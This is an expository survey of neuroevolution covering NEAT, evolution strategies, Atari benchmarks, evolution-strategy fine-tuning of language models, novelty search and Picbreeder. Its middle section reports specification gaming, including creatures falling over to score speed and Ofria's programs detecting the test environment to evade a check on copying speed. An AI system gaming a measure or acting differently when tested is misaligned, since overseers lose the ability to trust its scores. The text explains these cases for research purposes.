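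NEAT is still in use, mostly for small control problems. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, attribute its trouble with larger problems to its reliance on random mutations, which give little guidance when there are many weights to set. They let NEAT evolve the wiring while a reward-driven learning rule set the weights during each network's lifetime. On four control tasks, the combination reached higher final fitness than NEAT alone with the same amount of simulation.

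HyperNEAT, which Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci published in 2009, handles large networks by changing what the genome describes. It gives every neuron in the large network a position in space. To set the weight between two neurons, the program feeds their coordinates into a small second network and uses its output as the weight. NEAT evolves only the small network, so the same genome can describe a hundred connections or a million. If the small network responds only to the distance between two neurons, the same local pattern of wiring repeats across the large network. An encoding that described groups of neurons together had a similar advantage in the box with four lights and levers.

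HyperNEAT later played Atari video games, with very uneven results. It scored 2,260 on *Frostbite*, where a leading gradient-based method scored 180, but only 2.8 on *Breakout*, where that method scored 552.

### Estimating a slope from scores

Evolution strategies take a different approach to large networks. Moving a genome θ towards its better-scoring altered copies amounts to estimating which way is uphill:

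gradient ≈ (1/σ) × average of F(θ + σε)·ε.

F is the fitness, ε is a random change with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the changes. The formula works because, for small σ, F(θ + σε) is roughly F(θ) + σε·F′(θ), where F′ is the slope. Multiplying by ε and averaging removes the first term, because ε averages zero, and turns the second into σF′(θ), because ε² averages one. Dividing by σ leaves the slope, F′(θ).

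Suppose a genome has a single weight θ, and its fitness F = −(θ − 3)² is highest at θ = 3. Starting from θ = 0 with σ = 0.1, adding σε for ε = +1 and ε = −1 produces two copies with weights of 0.1 and −0.1. Their fitnesses are −(2.9)² = −8.41 and −(3.1)² = −9.61. The average of F·ε is (−8.41 + 9.61)/2 = 0.6, and dividing by σ gives 6, which equals the true slope, −2(θ − 3), at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.6.

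Each copy by itself would have given a useless estimate, −84.1 from the first and +96.1 from the second. Testing every change together with its opposite cancels most of this error. Subtracting the average score, −9.01, from each copy's score also helps. This leaves +0.6 and −0.6, and each copy by itself then gives an estimate of 6. With many weights, each random change alters all of them at once, and it takes many copies to separate the useful part of the change from the rest.

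The method does not require differentiating F, so F can be the outcome of a whole game or a whole simulated life. But its population consists of variations on a single network, so it cannot maintain several different designs at once, as NEAT does with its species.

### Walking and Atari in 2017

The usual way to train networks on such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and gradient descent makes those that led to reward more likely. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI compared this approach with evolution strategies in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They made evolution strategies fast by spreading the copies over many processors. Each processor had all the others' random seeds and could rebuild their changes from these, so the processors had to exchange only scores.

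One task was to make a simulated humanoid walk. Evolution strategies took about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and ten minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total, while reinforcement learning took about a day. Some of the evolved humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with the reinforcement learning method they used for comparison. On smaller walking and hopping robots, evolution strategies needed up to eight times as much simulated experience to match that method, though they needed less on the simplest tasks.

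They also trained networks on 51 Atari games, using the screen image as input. Training took about an hour per game on 720 processors. Evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than A3C, a reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day. They used about three times as many frames of play but roughly the same amount of computation. Success depended on rescaling the signals inside the network, which made the behaviour of its randomly altered copies more varied. With the standard design, many copies pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so selection had few differences to act on.

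According to Salimans and colleagues, evolution strategies have an advantage when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects. A method that assigns credit to individual actions becomes noisier as the number of actions grows, while evolution strategies assign a single score to the whole episode.

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) tested whether a plain genetic algorithm could also handle large networks. Their version used no estimated slope, crossover or species. It repeatedly kept the best of 1,000 networks and added random noise to copies of them. Each network had more than four million weights, but the program could store it in a few thousand bytes by recording only the random seeds of its mutations.

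On 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm did about as well as evolution strategies, A3C and DQN, the method that first made Atari a standard test. The genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and DQN each had the best score on three games, and A3C on four. A run took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, against seven to ten days for DQN. The comparison was rough because the DQN scores came from the original version, which others had since improved, and which was trained on a fifth as many frames. On humanoid walking, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and ended slightly worse.

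Such and colleagues also tested random search, which generated networks without any selection and kept the best. It beat DQN on three of the 13 games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In *Frostbite*, the player must jump between moving ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it. In less than an hour, random search found a network that did this and scored 3,620, while DQN averaged 797. The network still had a median score of 3,170 over 200 runs with slightly different starts, so it had not merely memorised one lucky sequence of moves. Selection did help, since the genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, significantly on nine. But some of the games were evidently much easier than reputed, so a high score on them was weak evidence of a capable agent.

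In a maze where pursuing a higher score led into a dead end, every method that did so failed, but a search for new behaviour solved the maze.

### Fine-tuning language models

Language models are far larger than any of these networks. Developers first train them by gradient descent to predict text and then fine-tune them for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with evolution strategies instead of reinforcement learning, adjusting every weight in models with up to eight billion weights.

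The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. In each round, the program made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, had each copy answer the problems, and scored the answers. It then subtracted the average score from each copy's score and combined the 30 changes, weighting each in proportion to the difference. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution on all seven models, but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

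| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

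It is surprising that 30 copies were enough, because 30 random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions capture on average only about one part in 230 million of the gradient's squared length. Salimans and colleagues had already suggested why such a search might still work. The difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score independently, and there can be far fewer of these than there are weights. For example, if every input to a network appears twice, the number of weights doubles but the problem is no harder. A model that can already read the problem and do arithmetic probably needs adjusting in only a few respects, and a great many different changes to its weights would make those adjustments.

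Computing time still limited population size, because every copy had its own full set of weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduced that time with a method called EGGROLL. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, almost 17 million in all, EGGROLL can draw one random number for each row and one for each column, then change each weight by the product of its two numbers. Only 8,192 numbers are then needed to describe how a copy differs from the original, and the processor can run many copies together. Each copy's change has a very restricted form, but adding many of them together removes that restriction. For models with a billion weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster, and on reasoning tasks the results were competitive with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

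In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* how much the restricted changes reduce the accuracy of the estimated slope. In a simplified model of a layer 4,096 neurons wide, the random error increased by only 0.098%. They also replaced the paired tests of each change and its opposite with a single test. In 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights and equal computing time, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none.

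Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch. The model was a recurrent network that calculated only in small whole numbers, which makes it unsuitable for ordinary gradient descent. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 and found that large populations were necessary. The best error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained with a basic form of gradient descent. Guessing all byte values with equal probability would give 8, while large language models usually reach about 1 or less. So a network can start to learn language from scratch through evolution, but this one was still a very poor language model.

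### Outside the task

The walking and Atari networks only had to do the task they were selected for. Each Atari game had its own network, and the tests varied only how long the player stood idle at the start. Researchers have only recently compared evolution with reinforcement learning in detail on tasks that change.

*When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) tested neuroevolution and reinforcement learning on series of tasks in which skills from one could help with the next. Reinforcement learning's performance often collapsed when the task changed, and the evolutionary methods got further through the series. The study did not measure whether the networks could still do the earlier tasks.

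Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) filled that gap with a larger comparison, *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*. They tested evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and several forms of reinforcement learning, including three that other researchers had designed for changing tasks. The 18 settings included pole balancing, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and the Kinetix physics puzzles. In each run the task changed repeatedly, without any signal to the program. A change could shift the sensor readings, alter the physics or reverse the effects of the actions. Each run had either 20 tasks in a row or two tasks that alternated.

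Nisioti and colleagues scored each method by its network's performance at the end of training on each task, minus how much of that performance it had lost by the end of the run. On this measure, evolution strategies were the best method in eight of the 18 settings, significantly ahead of every reinforcement learning method. No reinforcement learning method had a comparable lead over the evolutionary methods in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best, scoring highest in ten settings, but it forgot more than evolution strategies in all 18.

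Nisioti and colleagues propose an explanation based on how evolution strategies work. The method scores altered copies of a network, so it favours networks that still do well after small random changes. Suppose one solution lies on a sharp peak where fitness falls by 1,000ε² when a weight changes by ε, and another on a broad peak where it falls by ε². With random changes of typical size 0.1, copies of the first lose 10 points on average and copies of the second only 0.01, so the method favours the second unless the sharp peak is about 10 points higher. Many other networks around a broad peak also do the task, and some of them may do the next task too. Nisioti and colleagues measured how far they could alter each network before it failed. Evolution strategies had found the broadest peaks, and the more the broad regions for successive tasks overlapped, the better a method did on the combined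 measure.

The same preference is a weakness when a good solution needs fine tuning. On HalfCheetah, reinforcement learning reached higher scores than evolution, even when the task never changed. Evolution strategies also failed in two simple environments when the effects of the actions were reversed. After the change, nearly all the copies scored the same. If every F in the formula is equal, the average of F·ε is close to zero, so the genome barely changes. The genetic algorithm's population was more varied and sometimes already contained a network that could do the reversed task.

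In these experiments, Nisioti and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out test by scoring each network on the next task before training it on that task. Evolution strategies scored highest in ten of the 14 settings reported, and in eight of those ten they did significantly better than every reinforcement learning method. However, most of the new tasks were variants of the old ones. In Kinetix, by contrast, each new level could require a different body and a different way of moving, and no method could do anything useful on a level it had not trained on.

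The study did not include the second test of generality, learning within a lifetime. When performance recovered after a change, it was because the program altered the weights over further generations, so no individual network had to learn the new task during its own life.

According to Nisioti and colleagues, studies have been inconclusive on whether language models forget less when trained with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning. One of those studies, by Immanuel Abdi and colleagues, is titled *Evolutionary strategies at scale lead to catastrophic forgetting* (2026).

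### The optimiser or the task

On one reading of this history, the search method was the obstacle. Evolution produced small, narrow networks because it could not produce large ones, and each better method brought harder tasks within reach. NEAT's solutions to the easier pole-balancing task had at most four middle neurons, and 15 years later a simple genetic algorithm could handle four million weights. Training a language model from scratch, even a poor one, became practical only with EGGROLL's very large populations. The search method also clearly matters for networks with parts that gradient descent cannot train.

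The other reading is that evolution produced what the tasks required, and they required very little. The pole-balancing results support this. NEAT searched far more efficiently than rival methods, but its networks coped with no more starting positions than theirs did. A better optimiser finds a pole balancer sooner, but the task doesn't select for any other ability. On Atari, evolution and reinforcement learning searched in quite different ways and both produced specialists, because each game rewarded only its own score. On Kinetix, networks with more than a million weights failed on unseen levels whichever method had trained them.

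The fine-tuned models' broad abilities came from predicting text, before evolution began, so fine-tuning is not a counterexample. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting model. With the same method, settings and task, the smallest Qwen model reached 14.4% and the largest 66.8%. The score before fine-tuning does not predict the result exactly. Llama-3.1 went from 8.1% to 61.2%, though it too had already learned to read and calculate. Thirty copies per round were enough to improve such abilities, but nobody has shown that so few could create them, and Sarkar and colleagues needed far larger populations when they started from random weights.

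The task explains the narrowness of the older results better than the optimiser does, though the optimiser still limits what evolution can build from scratch. To test the two explanations fairly, researchers would need to evolve a large network from random weights on a task broad enough to require general ability. The whole-number language model comes closest, but at 3.40 bits per byte it is too weak for tests of its generality to reveal much.

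## Mazes, Picbreeder and misleading fitness measures

If the task largely determines what evolves, an experimenter who wants a particular ability has to write a fitness function that rewards it. But individuals may score well without having the ability, or the ability may never evolve because the steps towards it score badly.

### High scores without the ability

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved some of the best-known creatures in the field. Their bodies were made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world, and a network of simple computing units moved the joints. The genome held instructions for growing both the body and the network, so one description of a flipper, with its neurons, could produce four flippers. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims describes many separate simulations that selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following a light or competing for a green cube. A typical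 run had 300 creatures, kept the best fifth in each generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations. Some runs produced swimmers that wound through the water like snakes, and others produced creatures that crawled like inchworms. The best followers had evolved to approach a light from several test positions, and they passed a weak held-out test by following it along new paths when Sims moved it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes Sims's first attempt to evolve walking. The fitness function measured a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over, some with a somersault. He fixed this by running the simulation without friction or muscle forces before scoring began, until every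 creature had collapsed and its centre of mass had stopped sinking. Falling also won some contests in Sims's *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), where creatures competed for a cube. Tall creatures fell onto the cube before their opponents could reach it, so Sims made taller creatures start farther back.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall, which rose about 7 centimetres off the ground. But some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that was lowest at the start got from the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times higher, also without jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and the foot of the pole swung up as the creature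 toppled head first.

In another case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that could learn by changing their connections during life. Each network met a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and received a reward or a punishment when it ate one. The program randomly chose which objects were edible in each generation, so the genome could not store the answer. The best networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could be right every time by doing the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order. With equal amounts of food and poison, the trick would then be right only about half the time.

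Each of these repairs depended on someone noticing that the behaviour was wrong. That is easy when a creature is supposed to walk and falls over instead. The problem was harder to notice in the food and poison networks, because their scores suggested that they were learning and only their nearly empty wiring showed that they weren't. A held-out test with the objects in a different order would have exposed the problem.

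Fixing a misleading fitness measure once may not be enough. Charles Ofria, who worked with small self-copying programs rather than neural networks, wanted to study how they coped with frequent mutations. To do this, he had to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and programs evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs as random as those in the main environment. In response, programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied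 itself faster than its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 that researchers submitted. They suspect that the most common surprise in the field is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for, but a collection of anecdotes can't show how common it is.

### Deception and the search for novelty

A fitness function can be deceptive even if its highest score correctly describes success. Suppose robots in a maze are scored on how close they end up to the exit. A robot with the highest score has reached the exit and solved the maze. But selection will favour robots that drive into a dead end next to the exit, and every route out of the dead end begins by lowering the score.

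The usual remedies are to keep the population diverse or to lead it through a series of easier tasks. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley argue that a diverse population still follows the same misleading score, and that a series of easier tasks requires the experimenter to know the intermediate steps, or stepping stones, in advance. The more ambitious the goal, the harder these are to guess. Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards individuals only for behaving differently from those before them.

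The experimenter first decides how to describe a behaviour in numbers and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a behaviour x is then its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are these nearest neighbours. The record contains the current population and an archive of past behaviours. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a set threshold when it first appears. Without the archive, the population could drift back to old behaviours and earn credit for them again.

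Suppose k is 3 and a robot's behaviour is the place where it ends up. If the three nearest endpoints on record are 1, 2 and 3 units away, its novelty is 2. Another robot ends up in an unexplored corridor, where the three nearest endpoints are 20, 22 and 24 units away. It scores 22 and is more likely to reproduce, even if it is farther from the exit. Its offspring soon fill that part of the corridor, so the score for ending there falls and robots that reach somewhere new score highest.

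Lehman and Stanley expect this pressure to produce more complex behaviour over time, because there are only so many simple behaviours. At first, a two-legged robot can do something new by falling in a different way. Once the archive contains those falls, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. In their experiment with a simulated biped, novelty search produced robots that walked significantly farther than robots selected for distance.

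Their main experiment used mazes. The robot had six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal, and a network evolved with NEAT controlled its turning and speed. Keeping the other settings the same, Lehman and Stanley selected robots by how close to the goal they ended, by how novel their endpoints were, or at random. The first two scores depended only on where the robot stopped, so neither method used more information than the other about what the robot had done.

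In the harder maze, dead ends led towards the goal, and the real route first went through areas with much lower fitness. Novelty search, selection for closeness to the goal and random selection each had 40 runs of up to 250,000 robots. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs, after about 35,000 robots on average. Selection for closeness to the goal solved it in three runs and random selection in four, so the fitness function was no more useful than chance. In an easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based selection both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots and fitness-based selection about 56,000. Novelty search also found simpler networks, with an average of 25 connections instead of 67.

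These results concern how evolution reaches a solution. A robot that solves one maze may still fail in another, and the novelty score does not favour robots that could solve both.

### Who decides what is new

Novelty search does not reward progress towards a goal, but people still choose how to measure behaviour. A robot's endpoint is a convenient measure in a maze, where the whole problem is reaching a particular place. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot by its distance from the goal. Robots at the same distance counted as identical, even if they were in opposite parts of the maze, and novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

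Later experiments partly automated the choice of measure. The program collected behaviour from a set of training mazes and learned a new measure from it. The learned measure's advantage over a hand-written one grew as the mazes got harder. But the program needed an initial measure to collect the behaviour, and it applied the learned measure to mazes of the same general kind.

A second worry is that the space of possible behaviours may be too large to explore. To test this, Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze, so that a robot could wander into an endless empty plain. Reaching a new spot on the plain counts as novel but does nothing to improve maze navigation. Novelty search now succeeded in five of 100 runs and fitness-based search in two, which is not a significant difference.

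In another test, they kept the maze closed but recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, so that 400 numbers described each behaviour. The search's performance hardly changed, even though it could have got lost among endless variations of the same route. Lehman and Stanley argue that NEAT's small starting networks cannot produce very elaborate wandering, so the search finds simple, orderly routes first. It probably also helped that the robot can move only a short distance between recordings, so each position nearly determines the next.

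So a long description does little harm if the world limits what the robot can do, but in an open world the search can fail even with a short description. This matters for general intelligence because a world rich enough to require it would allow countless behaviors that are different but useless.

### Why learning can be deceptive

Many researchers want to evolve networks that learn, and deception is a particular problem in this work. The standard test is a T-maze, in which a simulated robot drives up a corridor and turns left or right at the end. One arm holds a large reward and the other a small one, and the rewards occasionally swap places. The robot goes through the maze repeatedly, and it can do well only by remembering what it found and changing arms when the large reward has moved.

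Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009), in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, point out that evolution can at first improve fitness more easily without learning. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the large reward is worth 1, the small one is worth 0.2, and they swap places once, halfway through a life of 100 trials. A robot that always turns left gets the large reward in 50 trials and the small one in the other 50, for a total of 50 + 10 = 60.

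A good learner returns to the same arm after a large reward and switches after a small one. It makes one mistake when the rewards change places and, half the time, another on the first trial. Each mistake lowers its total by 0.8, so its average total is 100 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 98.8.

A robot can be close to being a good learner and still score less than robots that always turn left, which score 60. One such robot has a complete learning mechanism, but the changes in its connections also disturb its steering, so it crashes in half of the trials and gets nothing from them. It scores about 49. Another has the right mechanism with one sign reversed, so it changes arms after a large reward and stays after a small one. It spends nearly all its life in the wrong arm and scores about 21, although one further mutation could make it a perfect learner. Under strong selection, robots that always turn left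 will usually replace both kinds of half-formed learner before that mutation occurs.

The trap gets worse when learning adds less to the score. If the small reward were worth 0.9, always turning left would score 95 and perfect learning 99.85, so even slight clumsiness would cancel the advantage of learning. Many of Lange and Sprekeler's networks fell into a similar trap.

Novelty search can let the robot with the reversed sign reproduce in spite of its poor score. If the measure of behaviour records which arm the robot chose in each trial, this robot counts as new, because robots with fixed habits don't respond to rewards. In a T-maze with adjustable deceptiveness, Risi and colleagues found that novelty search did significantly better than selection by fitness. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) then analysed the search and found that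 it kept potential stepping stones to learning that selection by fitness had missed.

The same difficulty affects other cognitive abilities. Memory needs one mechanism for storing information and another for using it later, and neither is useful alone. Communication requires one individual to send a signal and another to respond to it. In *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* (2014), Lehman and Miikkulainen report that novelty search often evolved the cognitive behaviours they wanted.

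The experimenter can also remove the trap by not counting early mistakes, as Miconi did. Novelty search doesn't change the task, but its success in T-mazes is modest evidence about general learning. A robot that has learned to choose between two arms has learned one bit, and the experimenters knew roughly what an adaptive robot would do when they chose how to describe its behaviour.

### Picbreeder

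Picbreeder was a website, online from 2008 until about 2016, where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones were worth keeping. Each picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN). The network took each point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned a colour for that point.

A Picbreeder visitor chose one or more pictures from a set and got a new set of offspring, mutated by NEAT, to choose from. A typical visitor published a picture after about 20 generations, and anyone else could continue from it. A surviving dataset contains 9,758 published pictures with their ancestry.

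Picbreeder had no set target, and visitors often ended up with something they could not have planned. In one line of descent, a face led to an eye, the eye to a frog and the frog to a car. A visitor who wanted a car from the start would probably not have kept the face. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, argues that this is normal and that stepping stones often don't resemble what they lead to.

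Researchers tested this directly by taking pictures that Picbreeder had already produced and using them as targets for the same algorithm and the same kind of network. Both had produced the pictures before, so neither would explain a failure. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolution towards a single target picture fails, although making the search explore more widely helps. Gradient descent works well on a network whose layout a person has fixed in advance. The targets are therefore deceptive for a search that keeps whatever looks most similar, but some methods that aim at a target can reach them.

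### Same picture, different network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a Picbreeder network that draws a skull with networks trained by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull, to see whether gradient descent builds the same kind of network. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder network in the regular layers of a conventional network, without changing its computation, so that they could compare the networks layer by layer. Every neuron inside such a network has a value at each point of the picture, so they could display each neuron as an image and see how the skull forms from one layer to the next.

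The final pictures matched, but the networks represented them very differently. The trained networks had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that things that ought to be independent affect one another, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network came close to a unified factored representation, in which each idea has one mechanism and independent ideas don't affect one another.

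Symmetry is a simple example. Some neurons in these networks apply a bell-shaped function, such as e^(−x²), which has the same value at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 (about 0.78). If everything later in the network depends on x only through that neuron, the picture is symmetrical, and a change to the later part alters both halves together. Another network could draw the same picture with separate mechanisms for the left and right halves that happen to match, but changing one of its weights may make the picture lopsided.

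Kumar and colleagues tested this by varying individual weights. The better organised networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of their picture. The researchers think the same difference could matter in large AI systems. If a model does arithmetic with one mechanism in physics problems and another in calculus problems, improving one will not improve the other. The model might also do well where it has many examples and badly where it has few, because it applies the general principle only in some places. If they are right, two networks could have equal fitness scores on the selection tasks but differ greatly in generality.

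The direct evidence is limited to a handful of small networks, each of which draws a single picture. Kumar and colleagues compare such a picture to everything a large language model knows, because it shows the network's response to every possible input. They call this a rough analogy and their paper a position paper meant to start a discussion. Nobody can display a language model's full behaviour this way, so it is difficult to check whether the disorder they describe occurs there to the same degree.

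The two networks also differ in several ways at once. The Picbreeder network had no target, grew from a small network, came from a long series of different pictures, and was selected by people. Any of these might explain its orderly structure. People may have selected for that structure indirectly, because if all of a picture's mutants are garbled, the next visitor has nothing worth choosing. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed target to produce similar disorder, and think more open-ended use of gradient descent might produce less, so they do not blame gradient descent itself.

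### Replacing the visitors with AI models

Picbreeder is hard to repeat or vary because it depends on people. In 2026, Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. Ten copies of a model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked in parallel on a shared archive. In each session, a copy looked at 100 archived pictures and either continued from one or started afresh. It then chose parents from a set of 15 pictures in each of 20 generations and published the result with a title. Other copies rated the pictures from 1 to 5. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and was repeated six times.

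Earle and colleagues compared the archives by how well the pictures covered a list of 1,824 everyday objects, how varied the pictures looked, and how varied Gemini's one-sentence descriptions of them were. Higher numbers are better.

| Who chose | Objects covered | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini, standard version | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
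| Gemini with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The standard version made more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more varied ones. It often published dozens of small variations on one form, such as a fox or a fishbone. Its steps were also smaller than those of human visitors. One line of descent reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, without any leaps like the one from a face to a frog.

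Variety increased when Earle and colleagues replaced a quarter of the model's choices with random ones, and increased further when they gave the copies different personalities. Ten personalities were too few, because each copy kept continuing from its own earlier pictures. One copy, whose instructions mentioned the dry red of terracotta, produced almost identical red squares. With a thousand personalities, the 100 pictures a copy saw seldom included its own, so it had to continue from another copy's.

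A thousand personalities did slightly better than people on the variety of descriptions. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, and Gemini still wrote very different descriptions of them. The high score was therefore partly another case of satisfying a measure without having the quality it was supposed to capture, although this measure played no part in selection.

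A better model may not be enough to close the gap, since the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor and fixated more on perfecting particular forms. Earle and colleagues aimed to recreate the conditions of Picbreeder and did not examine whether their networks were as well organised as the skull's. Their system would allow that test, and it could also separate explanations that the original comparison confounded, for example by giving only some of the models a target.

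## Evolved bodies and lifetime learning: what harder terrain selects for

In the T-maze, selection removed robots whose ability to learn had only partly evolved, because robots with fixed habits scored higher. But once individuals can learn, their learning can lead evolution to solutions it would otherwise almost never find. Hinton and Nowlan showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) with a model small enough to work through by hand.

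### Twenty genes and one right answer

In the model, a network has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. One combination helps the animal reproduce, and all the others are equally useless, including those with 19 connections right. The fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike, so selection has no gradient to follow. A random genome has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of encoding the useful combination.

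Hinton and Nowlan let each gene take a third value, "learnable". During its life, an individual keeps trying random settings for its learnable connections until it finds the right combination or runs out of time. In the first generation, each gene is right with probability 1/4, wrong with probability 1/4 and learnable with probability 1/2. A single wrong gene rules out success, because the individual can't change it. The chance that none of the 20 genes is wrong is 0.75²⁰, so about three individuals in a thousand can find the answer by trial.

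How soon an individual finds the correct combination depends on how many genes it has to learn. With k learnable genes, each guess has one chance in 2ᵏ of being right. An individual with ten learnable genes needs 1,024 guesses on average, one with nine needs 512, and one with five needs 32. Replacing a learnable gene with the correct fixed value halves the average search and leaves the individual more of its life to benefit from the answer. Fitness therefore rises gradually as more genes are fixed correctly, so selection can favor each step toward the full combination.

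This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Nothing an individual learns passes into its genes, but learning changes which genes are worth having. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection then favours individuals with less to learn, so what early generations had to learn becomes inborn in later ones. This pressure weakens as fewer learnable genes remain. With two left, the search takes four guesses on average, and making one inborn saves only two.

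Learning can increase the number of guesses a search needs. Suppose each individual can make 1,000 guesses in its lifetime. Summed over every possible number of learnable genes, the chance that a first-generation individual finds the answer is about one in 1,800. That is about 1.8 million guesses per success, more than the roughly one million random genomes that a search without learning would need. Learning helps because each guess no longer requires a birth, and because partly right genomes start to leave more offspring. In a computer simulation, though, each guess still takes computation.

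The model also shows why the Baldwin effect does not necessarily favour general ability. The right combination never changes, so selection steadily replaces learning with inborn connections. If one connection later had to be different, an individual with all 20 genes fixed would fail, while one that could still learn that connection would cope.

In *Learning and Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out other special features of the model. For example, learning is blind guessing, and mutation and learning alter the same connections in the same way. They cite a 1997 study in which Giles Mayley varied the penalty for learning and how reliably similar genomes produced similar behaviour. Learned traits became inborn more readily when the penalty was high and similar genomes reliably produced similar behaviour. In some conditions, the penalty for learning outweighed its benefit.

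Individuals can also learn something different from what selection rewards. In an experiment that Nolfi and colleagues published in 1994, networks moved around a grid, and the 20 out of 100 that found the most food reproduced. During its life, each network also learned to predict where the nearest food would appear after its next move. It needed no teacher, because its next sensory input showed the correct answer. Offspring inherited the weights their parent was born with, plus mutations, but nothing the parent had learned. Even so, populations that learned to predict improved faster at finding food, and became better at it, than populations that didn't learn.

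### Four thousand bodies

All these individuals lived in very simple worlds. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) combined evolution and learning on a much larger scale to test whether harder environments produce animals that learn new tasks better. Evolution designed the body, and each individual had to learn to control it.

The genome described a body as a tree of parts. The head was a sphere, and motorised hinges connected cylindrical limbs to it or to other limbs. Gupta and colleagues allowed up to ten limbs and listed the permitted values for each property, such as three limb lengths, six densities and 13 ranges of joint movement, which gave about 10¹⁸ possible bodies. These genomes listed the body's parts directly, whereas Sims's could grow several flippers from one description. Mutations added or removed limbs, changed their size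 or density, or altered the joints. All bodies had to be symmetrical, which made left-right balance easier to learn.

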